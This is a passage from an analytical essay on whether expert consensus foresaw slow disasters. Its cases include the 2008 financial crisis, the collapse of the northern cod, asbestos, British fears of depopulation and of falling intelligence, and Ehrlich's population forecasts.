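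The index also performed poorly beyond these four countries. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) studied 177 countries and territories and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death. Places where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. But Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped to produce the index, found that higher-scoring countries had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for the age of their populations. Even if they are right about the average, the index misjudged the countries it ranked highest. It measured laboratories, plans and laws, but could not measure whether leaders would use them in time. Its warning that no country was fully prepared was correct, and the average score was only 40 out of 100.

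### What the successful warnings had in common

In all three cases, experts understood a mechanism before the worst harm arrived. They knew how chlorine destroys ozone, how carbon dioxide traps heat and how viruses pass from animals to people. They had also seen early signs. Lovelock had detected CFCs in the air, instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii had recorded rising carbon dioxide since 1958, and experts had learned from SARS what a new coronavirus could do. They also had several independent sources of data, such as thermometers, satellites and ice cores for warming.

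Expert forecasts failed where experts lacked a tested account of the mechanism. Modellers had no equations for the ozone-destroying reactions on Antarctic clouds or for fast-flowing ice, and nobody had a tested theory of how governments behave in a pandemic. The same gap probably explains why the specialists in Tetlock's long-range study did worse at forecasting border changes than the spread of nuclear weapons.

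These three features may be less useful than they look, because all three cases come from a list of warnings that proved right. If experts also understood the mechanism and had good data when they missed a disaster or predicted one that never came, the features would not help identify a reliable consensus.

### Foreseeing a disaster and acting on it

A consensus can be right without having any effect. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collects case studies on hazards from asbestos to overfishing. In its preface, the head of the European Environment Agency concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Effective action usually came years or decades after the first credible warning, and for some hazards more than a century after.

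Governments acted faster on CFCs than on global warming, although the forecasts of warming were much better. They restricted CFCs 13 years after the first warning, when estimates of the damage were still unreliable and the cause of the ozone hole was in dispute. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, however, have nearly doubled since the Charney report. The difference is probably due more to cost than to science. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas almost every part of the economy used fossil fuels.

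Governments prepared for a pandemic, but often for the wrong disease. The first report of the UK's official COVID-19 inquiry, published in 2024, found that the country had planned for influenza and had given too little thought to preventing a new disease from spreading. In the United States, officials spent much of 2019 on Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating a flu pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. It exposed shortages of protective equipment and confusion over who was in charge, and both problems recurred when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

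## Which slow disasters did expert consensus miss?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, most economists and regulators believed the financial system had become safer. In the mid-1980s, a few years before the northern cod stock collapsed, Canadian government scientists thought it was recovering. Both groups had years of data and heard from people who thought they were wrong. Asbestos is harder to classify, because inspectors and doctors noticed part of the danger early and the rest much later.

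### The financial crisis of 2008

Banks used to keep the mortgages they issued until the borrowers repaid them. By the early 2000s they could instead bundle thousands of mortgages and sell investors the right to the repayments, which is called securitization. They could also buy credit default swaps, contracts under which someone else covers the loss if a borrower defaults. In theory, a wave of defaults would then cost many investors a little money instead of ruining a few banks.

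Donald Kohn, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, called this outlook the "Greenspan doctrine", after the central bank's chairman, Alan Greenspan. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) argued that the new instruments had made financial institutions sturdier and the whole system better at absorbing shocks. His evidence was that growth and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and that banks had gone on lending when share prices fell steeply between 2001 and 2003.

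Kohn was replying to a speech by Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) accepted that the new markets had brought large benefits but worried about how they rewarded fund managers. Investors put much more money into funds that beat their rivals than they withdraw from funds that do badly. This encourages managers to take "tail" risks, which bring in a steady income in most years and a huge loss in a rare bad one. For example, a manager who guarantees other people's debts collects fees every year and seems to be doing well until a borrower defaults. Managers also have reason to copy one another, so many of them may be taking the same hidden risk.

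Rajan doubted that banks could rescue the markets if such a risk materialised. Banks often kept the part of each bundle of loans that would take the first losses, and they increasingly relied on markets that might stop working in a crisis.

Rajan pointed out that twenty calm years could not settle the argument, because a system with many tail risks also looks calm until one of them occurs. He added that a fall in share prices might do less harm than a shock to credit.

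Rajan did not predict the crisis, however. He said the changes might have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown, and he gave no date. If he had put the chance at 5% and Kohn at 1%, his Brier score after the crisis would have been only slightly better, at 0.90 to Kohn's 0.98.

American house prices peaked in 2006, and defaults on riskier mortgages soon rose across the country. Pooling mortgages reduces risk much less when the loans fail together. The formula that describes the limited value of a large panel of experts also applies to mortgages. If their losses have a correlation of 0.1, a pool of any size is no steadier than ten independent loans. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, credit froze around the world, and the worst economic crisis since the 1930s followed.

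### What the inquiries blamed

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on her question. In *The Global Financial Crisis*, Besley and Hennessy (2009) wrote to her that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. The Bank of England, among others, had warned that markets were underestimating risk. Besley and Hennessy blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". One large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but most risk calculations covered particular loans or products, and no single authority was responsible for the system as a whole.

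A rival letter, Progressive Economics' *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), called this explanation misleading and blamed an arrogant, narrow profession that made economists conform to its dominant ideas. If economists had to conform, their agreement was weak evidence from the start, whereas a failure of imagination can happen even among people who think independently.

The best evidence comes from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), which draws on internal documents and interviews with staff. The IMF was optimistic in public. In April 2006 it expected a slowing American housing market to have only a limited effect on the financial sector, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and securitization had spread the risk. A year later it thought global economic risks had declined.

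The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that most of the staff who reviewed a 2006 IMF report privately doubted its conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient. So did the IMF's management and many members of its Executive Board. In 2005 one board member had called the IMF's favourable assessment a description of "the calm before the storm". Governments reading the IMF's publications would have seen much more agreement than there was.

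Career worries help explain the gap. Several senior staff members told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Staff also hesitated to challenge American and British officials, who had more data and employed many highly qualified economists. Herding theory predicts that people will hide their doubts under these conditions.

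Other economists were sincerely mistaken because they relied on the same standard models of the economy, which included money and asset markets in only the most basic way and could not show how trouble in banks would spread. Olivier Blanchard, who became the IMF's chief economist in 2008, admitted the next year that he had until recently thought such matters relatively unimportant. The IMF's separate report on financial stability described many of the relevant risks, but in a survey, almost half the respondents from the departments that monitored individual countries said they seldom or never used it.

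IMF staff (IMF 2011) objected that "groupthink", the Evaluation Office's main diagnosis, was "as much a description as an explanation". Staff had arguably considered the contrary views and weighed them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence. Most financial experts outside the IMF, from all sorts of backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. The economists who had seen it coming were not diverse either, since most were macroeconomists with British or American doctorates.

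The reply also blamed missing data, such as which institutions held the risk. This defence is weaker because, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office pointed out, the IMF had praised securitization for spreading risk despite lacking data. If nobody knew who held the risk, the IMF should have said so.

The IMF already screened emerging economies for signs of crisis, but not rich ones. Using data from September 2007, the screening produced a medium or high vulnerability rating for every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. Some senior staff told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that telling rich countries they were on the list would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 staff tried a new version for rich countries on data available in 2006, and it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risks. That result proves little, because staff had designed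 the new version after the crisis. But Iceland's vulnerability was visible without a sophisticated test. Its banks had grown from about 100% of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000%, and in its 2007 report the IMF still judged them well placed to withstand shocks.

### The record on recessions

Economists' record on ordinary recessions suggests that their failure to predict the 2008 crisis was not an unlucky exception. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of about 12%. For each year, they checked whether private economists' average forecast was for growth or decline. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

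| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms | Forecasts of growth that were followed by a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 11.4% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 10.9% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 5.8% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 3.0% |

When forecasters in April predicted growth for the following year, the chance of a recession that year was 11.4%, barely below the overall rate of 11.7%. They were right about 1,150 of the 1,306 years, while someone who always predicted no recession would have been right about 1,153. Their rare recession warnings were somewhat informative, since 5 of the 13 came true, about three times the base rate.

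An economist who sees a one in four chance of recession will usually still predict growth, so a forecast of growth does not prove that the forecaster missed the danger. But forecasters who sensed the danger should at least have predicted slower growth than usual. An and colleagues found that early forecasts for recession years were very close to the average for all years, and began to fall below it only around the middle of the year before the recession.

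Prakash Loungani, who co-wrote the paper, had already found this weakness in forecasts for the 1990s, when private forecasters predicted only two of 60 recessions a year in advance. On his blog, Unassuming Economist (2012), he recalled that he had called the record of failure "virtually unblemished".

An and colleagues see some evidence that forecasters lack good information and models more than they lack incentives to be right, because forecasters also failed to predict unusually strong booms, which are good news. Economists might still avoid predicting recessions because clients don't like bad news. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* quotes a private forecaster who complained that most economists "are paid to be cheerleaders". But the IMF, which does not depend on selling forecasts to such clients, did no better than private forecasters. In April of the year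 before each recession, it had predicted 6 of the 153.

In 2022 forecasters made the opposite mistake. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation, and similar increases had often come before recessions. Economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* that October put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63% on average. A Bloomberg Economics model put it at 100%. No recession came, and the economy grew by nearly 3% in 2023. The survey average has a Brier score of 0.40, and Bloomberg's model has a score of 1, the worst possible. A forecast using the 12% base rate would have scored 0.01.

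A recession given a 63% chance should fail to occur more than a third of the time, so this error alone doesn't discredit the economists. It does show that they will predict a recession when they think they recognise a cause, and most saw none in 2007.

### The northern cod

People had fished the northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland for nearly five centuries before foreign trawlers greatly depleted it in the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, excluded most foreign boats and set quotas. Government scientists aimed for an annual catch of a little under a fifth of the fishable stock. They believed the cod was recovering strongly, and by the mid-1980s the annual quota had reached about 266,000 tonnes.

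Nobody can count cod directly. The scientists could work out how many fish had been alive in earlier years from the ages of the fish that boats had since landed, but this method works badly for recent years because most of the younger fish are still in the sea. For the current stock, they relied on how many cod research ships caught at randomly chosen places and how much commercial trawlers caught per hour.

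The trawlers' catch rate was misleading because cod crowd together as their numbers fall. Suppose a million tonnes of cod are spread evenly over 100 patches of sea, with 10,000 tonnes in each. If half the fish die and the rest gather in 50 patches, each of those still holds 10,000 tonnes. Trawler crews go where the fish are, so they catch as much per hour as before. Better equipment for finding fish can even make the catch rate rise while the stock shrinks.

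Random surveys did not have this flaw, but their results varied widely from year to year. An unusually high result in 1986 made the trawlers' figures look more believable.

Inshore fishers set traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive each summer, so they could not follow the fish to where they were crowded together. Their catches fell during the 1980s, and they complained that the fish were getting smaller. Government scientists thought cold water might be keeping the cod offshore.

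The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association asked three biologists at Memorial University, led by Derek Keats, to review the official stock assessments. The biologists concluded in 1986 that the government had consistently overestimated the stock and that boats were catching a much larger share of it than intended. The association wanted the offshore trawlers to catch less, so the review was easy to dismiss as biased.

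In 1989, with more survey results, the Canadian government's scientists decided that the northern cod stock was only about half as large as they had thought. A quota meant to take 18% of the fish would have taken about 36%. The scientists now calculated a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but ministers feared job losses and set it at 235,000. An independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, reported in 1990 that the scientists had been overconfident about short, unreliable data series.

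Canada closed its northern cod fishery in July 1992, when the stock had fallen to around 1% of its historical size. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government lifted the ban in 2024 but allowed a catch of only 18,000 tonnes.

The scientists were responsible for the overestimate, but not for the high quotas after 1989. Some researchers think that unusually cold water around 1990 killed many cod or drove them south. If so, an accurate assessment might not have saved the fishery, though it would have left more fish to survive the cold.

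### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous, fire-resistant minerals that builders and manufacturers used in insulation, cement and brakes. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. It can also cause lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, often decades later.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 the London doctor Montague Murray told a government committee about a patient with scarred lungs who had said the other ten people in his workroom were all dead. Murray added that he understood factories had since taken steps to reduce the dust. The committee left asbestos off the list of hazards for which workers could claim compensation.

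Experts could easily have checked. The European Environment Agency notes that between 1898 and the 1920s several people warned of the danger or recommended studies of workers' deaths, and that the techniques for monitoring workers' health already existed. Nobody monitored them systematically, presumably because people assumed that any serious harm would become obvious early enough to act. When a disease takes decades to develop, a generation of workers can be harmed before anyone notices.

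The British government finally commissioned a proper study in the late 1920s, which found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers examined, and in most of those with twenty years in the industry. Regulations in 1931 required factories to control dust in the dirtiest processes, but did little for the much larger number of people who installed or removed asbestos. Many officials thought the problem was under control.

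Proof that asbestos caused cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a British asbestos factory had about ten times the normal rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, many of them in people who had only lived near the mines.

Even after experts recognized that asbestos was dangerous, they underestimated the danger. In 1968 the British Occupational Hygiene Society proposed a limit on asbestos fibres in the air that it expected to keep the risk of early signs of asbestosis to about 1% over a working life. The estimate was based on men still employed at one factory, so it left out anyone who had become too ill to work. Ten years later the statistician Julian Peto calculated that about one in ten men exposed at that limit for fifty years of work might die of a disease caused by asbestos.

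Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report. In 2024, the United States banned the last type still in use there. The World Health Organization estimates that past exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

Experts therefore missed only part of the asbestos disaster. The European Environment Agency distinguishes dangers that nobody knows about from those that someone has discovered but decision-makers do not know about or do not act on. Mesothelioma was long an unknown danger, but asbestosis had been discovered by 1906 at the latest, and experts agreed about it after 1930. Most of the later delay came from governments and companies that did not want to bear the cost of acting.

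### Reassuring numbers and discounted warnings

The data that reassured experts in these cases came from samples that left out signs of the problem. Few Americans defaulted on their mortgages while house prices were rising, because borrowers who could not pay could sell or refinance. Trawlers measured the density of cod only where cod were still plentiful. The 1968 asbestos study examined men who were well enough to work. More data of the same kind would not have made the experts more accurate, although it would have made them more confident.

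Incentives mattered more in some cases than in others. IMF economists described pressure to conform, and asbestos manufacturers had an obvious interest in playing down the risk. An honest mistake about catch rates, however, could have caused much of the cod overestimate by itself. Economists also seem to have failed to predict recessions more because of poor information than because of pressure. Protecting dissenters would therefore have helped the IMF most, while the cod assessments mainly needed a better way to count fish.

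People in authority had heard the dissenters in all three cases. Murray gave evidence to a government committee, and the Keats review directly challenged the official assessments. Rajan was the IMF's chief economist, and his speech was on its website. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the speech had no effect on the IMF's work programme. Most staff members who explained why said colleagues had thought the danger improbable, though some said other departments resented Rajan's interest in financial matters.

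The experts who correctly predicted ozone loss and global warming understood the mechanism and could check their results against several independent sources. The experts in these three failures had less of both advantages. Economists' standard models included almost no banking system, the cod scientists' two main indicators could disagree, and nobody systematically studied asbestos workers for thirty years. This is some evidence that understanding the mechanism and having independent checks are signs of a reliable consensus, but three failures are too few to establish it.

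A sceptic can reply that in any large profession somebody will have predicted almost anything, so a dissenter who was right can always be found afterwards. The IMF's record supports this objection. Its main warning in those years was that America's trade deficit could cause a sudden fall in the dollar and a jump in interest rates. During the crisis, investors bought dollars for safety and interest rates fell to new lows. Someone in 2005 who listened to every serious warning would have prepared for a dollar crash as well as a banking crisis. In their reply, the IMF staff similarly argued that an organisation that warns more often will raise more false alarms and may lose its audience.

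The objection is strongest for the 2008 crisis. Rajan explained how a crisis could happen, but he offered no measurement that would have compelled Kohn to change his mind. The objection is weaker for the Keats review, which made a numerical claim that later surveys could test and drew on inshore catches that were free of the trawlers' bias. Officials could have seen at the time that the inshore and trawler catches showed opposite trends. The objection hardly applies to asbestos, since the 1906 committee had heard a doctor describe many deaths in one workroom and had no study showing that the dust was safe.

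## Which predicted disasters never came?

A planner who acts on every serious warning will sometimes prepare for a disaster that never comes. In the 1930s many British experts feared depopulation, and some also feared that each generation was less intelligent than the last. By the 1960s the best-known fear was that the world had too many people to feed. All three warnings were based on trends that researchers had measured more or less correctly.

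### Depopulation

At the birth rates of 1935, the average British woman would have had 1.79 children, according to Works in Progress' *Understanding the Baby Boom* (2023). A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration, and it needed slightly more in 1935 because more children died young.

The statistician Enid Charles, author of *The Twilight of Parenthood* (1934), calculated how far low birth rates could shrink the population of England and Wales. Her basic method, which demographers still use, starts with the number of people of each age, subtracts those likely to die over the next few years, adds the children that women of each age are likely to have, and repeats. Over a century, the result depends mainly on the assumed birth rates. Charles's figures for 2035 ranged from 33.6 million down to 4.4 million, compared with about 40.6 million in 1935.

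The lowest projection, in which the population of England and Wales eventually fell to 4.4 million, made the headlines. It came from the first report of the Population Investigation Committee, a new research group on the falling birth rate. In 1937, New Zealanders could read in the Poverty Bay Herald's *Declining Population* that people then alive might have grandchildren living among dying towns and empty buildings. The committee's series projected 37.4 million people in 1960 and 8.6 million in 2020. Censuses counted about 46 million in 1961 and nearly 60 million in 2021.

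The committee stated that its projection was conditional on recent trends in birth and death rates continuing. But this assumption was extreme. The projected population falls by more than 4% a year between 2020 and 2035. To keep up a decline that fast, women would have to average only about 0.6 children each, fewer than in South Korea today.

Others made real predictions. Alexander Carr-Saunders, the committee's chairman, wrote in 1936 that once couples began choosing small families, fertility was "likely, if not certain" to fall below replacement and would be very hard to raise again. According to a 1937 article in The Spectator, Carr-Saunders, Charles and two other leading demographers agreed that Britain's population would be smaller and older within a generation. The economist John Maynard Keynes told the Eugenics Society the same year that a stationary or falling population was among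 the most certain things anyone knew about the future. William Beveridge warned in his 1942 plan for the British welfare state that the nation could not survive at its current birth rate.

Experts and elites agreed that the decline was coming and argued mainly about how bad it would be. Charles's critics objected most to her figure of 33.6 million, which they thought too high.

The baby boom had already begun in the mid-1930s in Britain, the United States, Sweden and France, so soldiers returning from the Second World War cannot have caused it. Works in Progress attributes it to cheaper housing, labour-saving appliances and much safer childbirth. In the United States, deaths in childbirth fell by 94% between 1936 and 1956, and one analysis credits medical advances with more than half of the rise in fertility. Appliances can't be the whole explanation, because the Amish, who shun most of them,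 had a baby boom too.

Nobody had a tested theory that would have predicted the baby boom, and the first influential explanation did not appear until 1961. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people have more children when they earn more than they grew up expecting to. In 1978 he used the theory to predict another boom in the mid-1980s, which never came.

The demographers of the 1930s had good reasons for their view. Nearly everywhere else, before and since, fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. They were also right that the population would age. But they erred in treating a strong pattern as a law, and in being nearly certain about how many children millions of couples would later choose to have.

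Their successors made the opposite mistake. Ross's *The Great Population Scare* collects the UK population projections that the government published each year from 1956.

| Year of projection | Projected population in 2000 |
|---|---|
| 1956 | 52.5 million |
| 1960 | 60.3 million |
| 1965 | 74.7 million |
| 1970 | 66.1 million |
| 1975 | 59.6 million |

Ross gives the actual population in 2000 as 59.6 million. Births had been rising when statisticians made the 1965 projection, so they assumed 1.53 million births in 2000, but there were only 679,000. At the peak of the scare, people talked of needing a new city the size of Birmingham every year.

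The 1975 projection matched the result exactly, but partly by luck. It assumed that there would be 972,000 births in 1989, when there were 777,000, and that more people would leave the country each year than arrive. Other errors must have offset the overestimate of births. As with the early climate models, a correct total doesn't prove that the forecasters understood its components.

### Declining intelligence

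The psychologist Raymond Cattell thought that Britain's children were also becoming less able. For his 1937 book, *The Fight for Our National Intelligence*, he tested about 3,700 ten-year-olds in Leicester and south Devon and recorded how many siblings they had. Brighter children had fewer, and a review with the same title describes the pattern as remarkably constant across the range of scores.

To predict national decline from family size, Cattell also had to assume that children largely inherit their intelligence. Suppose half of all couples have an IQ of 110 and two children, and half have an IQ of 90 and 2.5 children. If children matched their parents, the average would fall from 100 to 98.9 in one generation. If they were half as far from the average as their parents, it would fall by about half as much. Cattell estimated from his measurements that average IQ would fall by about one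 point every ten years. The Spectator's article on his findings predicted lower school standards, more delinquency and fewer readers of serious novels.

Other researchers agreed. *Intelligence and Fertility*, a 1940 paper, converted Cattell's figure to the more familiar Binet scale, which gave a fall of 1.5 to 2 points a generation, and reported a similar result from schoolchildren in Bath. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had already devoted about a third of his most famous book, published in 1930, to human heredity and the decline of civilisations. Godfrey Thomson, a leading designer of intelligence tests, said that year that the lower birth rate of the more capable classes was the most important social problem of the day. The press treated the rate of decline as fixed. *Human Intellect*, a 1939 newspaper article by P.M.W., extended it over 800 years, by which time the average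 person would have had what doctors then called "feeble-mindedness".

Among the dissenters was the geneticist Lionel Penrose, who had spent years studying people with learning disabilities. He rejected the "precipitate decline" that Cattell predicted (Penrose, in *Is our national intelligence declining?*). He later showed how average intelligence could stay constant even if fairly dull parents had more children than bright ones, provided that people with the lowest scores had very few.

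Unlike most slow catastrophes, this one could be tested quickly. In June 1932 Scottish schools gave one of Thomson's tests to 87,498 children, about 95% of those born in 1921 and still at school in Scotland. In 1945 Carr-Saunders passed on a suggestion that Scotland repeat the exercise to look for the "presumed decline" (Deary, 2013, *An intelligent Scotland*). The Eugenics Society, which campaigned to improve the population's heredity, helped pay for the repeat.

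On 4 June 1947, 70,805 Scottish children born in 1936 took the same intelligence test that an earlier group had taken in 1932. They averaged 36.7 out of 76, compared with 34.5 for the earlier group, according to Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947*. Cattell's predicted rate of decline implied a loss of about 1.5 IQ points over those fifteen years, but scores rose by the equivalent of roughly two. Most people involved had expected a decline, according to Ramsden's *A differential paradox* (2007), and brighter children still tended to come from smaller families.

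Thomson thought the question remained open. He suspected that children had become more familiar with intelligence tests, which would raise their scores without making them cleverer and might hide a real decline. In 1949 he was still suggesting to the Eugenics Society that poor families with bright children might receive money for education.

The suspicion was reasonable, since eleven-year-olds in 1947 probably knew more about such tests. But Thomson and his colleagues had chosen the test and would surely have taken a lower average as strong evidence of decline. A higher average therefore had to count at least somewhat against the theory, because a forecast can't be refuted if only the results that support it count.

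In 1962 American researchers proposed instead that the surveys had started from the wrong people. A survey of schoolchildren leaves out every adult who had no children. Suppose that of 100 adults with low scores, 40 are childless and the other 60 have four children each, while of 100 adults with high scores, 4 are childless and the other 96 average 2.5. Both groups have 240 children, so there is no selection for or against intelligence. A survey of the children would still find that the low-scoring families were much larger. Cattell and the Bath researchers had tested different children, but both had left out childless adults, so their agreement could not reveal the omission.

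IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Better schooling, health and nutrition are among the likely causes. Since the 1990s scores have fallen in several rich countries, including Norway and Denmark, though the encyclopedia article *Flynn effect* cites analyses that found scores still rising worldwide.

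Some genetic selection may be taking place. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied the genes of more than 100,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and found that a genetic score associated with longer schooling had fallen by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Researchers in a weaker study, described by PsyPost, inferred a genetic decline from the falling use of difficult words since 1850, though writers may choose simpler words for many other reasons. So Cattell could have been right about the direction of selection but wrong about what would happen to intelligence, because improvements in children's lives had a much larger effect.

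Fears of hereditary decline did enormous harm. American states operated on more than 60,000 people under sterilisation laws during the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany on about 400,000. Cattell's forecast came after these laws and so did not cause them, but it gave scientific support to the idea behind them. Britain never passed such a law, and The Spectator's article proposed birth control clinics, scholarships for able children and larger tax allowances for better-off parents.

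The usual argument for acting on an uncertain warning is that a precaution does less harm than the disaster it might prevent. Eugenicists ignored most of the harm their precautions would do because it fell on people whose interests they hardly considered.

### The population bomb

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisited a population forecast a month before the predicted date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had noticed that the growth rate of the world's population rose as the population grew. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then dN/dt = kN², and the solution, N = 1/(k(T − t)), becomes infinite at time T. The equation that best fitted their historical estimates was very close to this one, with T in November 2026. It gave a population of about 96 billion for the start of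 2025, when the actual population was about 8.2 billion.

Von Foerster presumably did not expect the population to become infinite, but population growth had been accelerating. It peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s, and many people doubted that farmers could keep up. William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, put a date in the title of their book *Famine 1975!* (1967). They recommended that the United States send food only to countries it could save, and they did not think it could save India.

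The biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) reached far more readers. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Ehrlich later called such passages scenarios, but he had stated these predictions unconditionally and said when the starvation would happen.

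Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary, compares Ehrlich's forecast with what followed. The world's population rose from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, while annual deaths fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8 by 2023. Life expectancy, a better test because young populations have low death rates anyway, rose from 57 years to 73.

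### Who agreed with Ehrlich?

Concern about population was widespread among politicians and scientists. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* recounts that in 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat to India to avert a famine, on condition that the country speed up its family planning campaign. Ehrlich had consulted agricultural scientists. Population Connection, a campaign group he helped found, blames his error on those scientists' failure to foresee how much crop yields would rise.

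But demographers, the experts on population, were mostly critical. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* describes how Ansley Coale, in his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America, challenged the idea that more people necessarily mean more pollution. A population half the size could still poison its air and water if nobody regulated waste. A few demographers did join the campaign, most notably Kingsley Davis. The others criticised it mainly among themselves, so newspaper readers could easily have taken Ehrlich's view for the expert consensus.

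Official scientific reports were more cautious than Ehrlich. In 1971 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that rapid population growth seriously hindered development in poor countries and that governments should try to slow it. In 1986 the academy's research arm, the National Research Council, reviewed the evidence again. It still thought slower growth would help most developing countries, but only modestly, and it saw little danger that population growth would exhaust the world's minerals and fuels. It argued that markets encourage people to save scarce materials and find substitutes. Experts had agreed that rapid growth was a problem, and later that it was a smaller one, but they had never broadly agreed that hundreds of millions of people were about to starve.

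Even Ehrlich's worst predictions contained some conventional numbers. *Population decline* quotes a 1971 speech in which he said that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of impoverished islands with "some 70 million hungry people". The government had projected 70.3 million three years earlier, so the population figure came from official statistics and Ehrlich added only the prediction of hunger.

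In his 2011 presidential address to the Population Association of America, the economist David Lam explained how the world had survived rapid population growth. Food production had grown faster than population in every decade since the 1960s, partly because of new crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. Poverty had fallen in much of the developing world, and women were having far fewer children. Lam acknowledged slower progress in sub-Saharan Africa, where food production per person had risen only slowly since the 1980s.

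Lam lost money on his optimism. During the address he offered to bet that food would become cheaper, and the demographer Stan Becker accepted. They compared average prices in 2011–2020 with those in 2001–2010, after adjusting for inflation. *A Wager on Global Food Prices 2001–2020* (Becker and Lam 2021) reports that the later average was 19% higher, so Lam owed Becker $194. Lam pointed out that prices had fallen for most of the decade after the bet, but from such a high level that the average still rose. He also noted that food cost about the same in 2020 as in 1960, although the world had added almost five billion people. Becker replied that depleted aquifers, overfishing and global warming could still make food scarce.

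### The bet on five metals

The wager imitated a more famous one. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. By 1990 the world had 800 million more people, yet all five metals were cheaper (Marketplace, 2025), and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

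Simon was lucky in the decade he bet on. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the time. Their actual decade was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

HumanProgress, a website that shares Simon's optimism, replied that the metals should be priced in hours of work. On that measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year bets up to 2019, because wages rose faster than prices. The two results differ because they use different definitions of "scarce". Under the first, a metal is scarcer when its price rises, and under the second, only when it takes more work to buy.

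| Way of replaying the bet | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prices adjusted for inflation, 1900–2008 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Prices compared with wages, 1900–2019 | 45.8% | 54.2% |

Both percentages are less reliable than they look. The bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the bet from 1951 to 1961, so the 99 bets contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study of ten separate decades, in which Simon won five. Kirchner adds in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that the result depends on which commodities are in the basket.

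The long-run trend is more informative than any single decade. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, whose analysis Econlib quotes, found that the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900, although the world was producing 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This is strong evidence against the idea that growth was about to exhaust these metals. It has little bearing on hunger or the natural world, Ehrlich's main concerns.

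In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on environmental trends such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes a later study in which Ehrlich and Schneider's indicators gave mixed results over the long run, while Simon's mostly improved. Both sides had offered to bet on the trends they understood best and would probably have done well on them.

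### Did the warnings prevent the famines?

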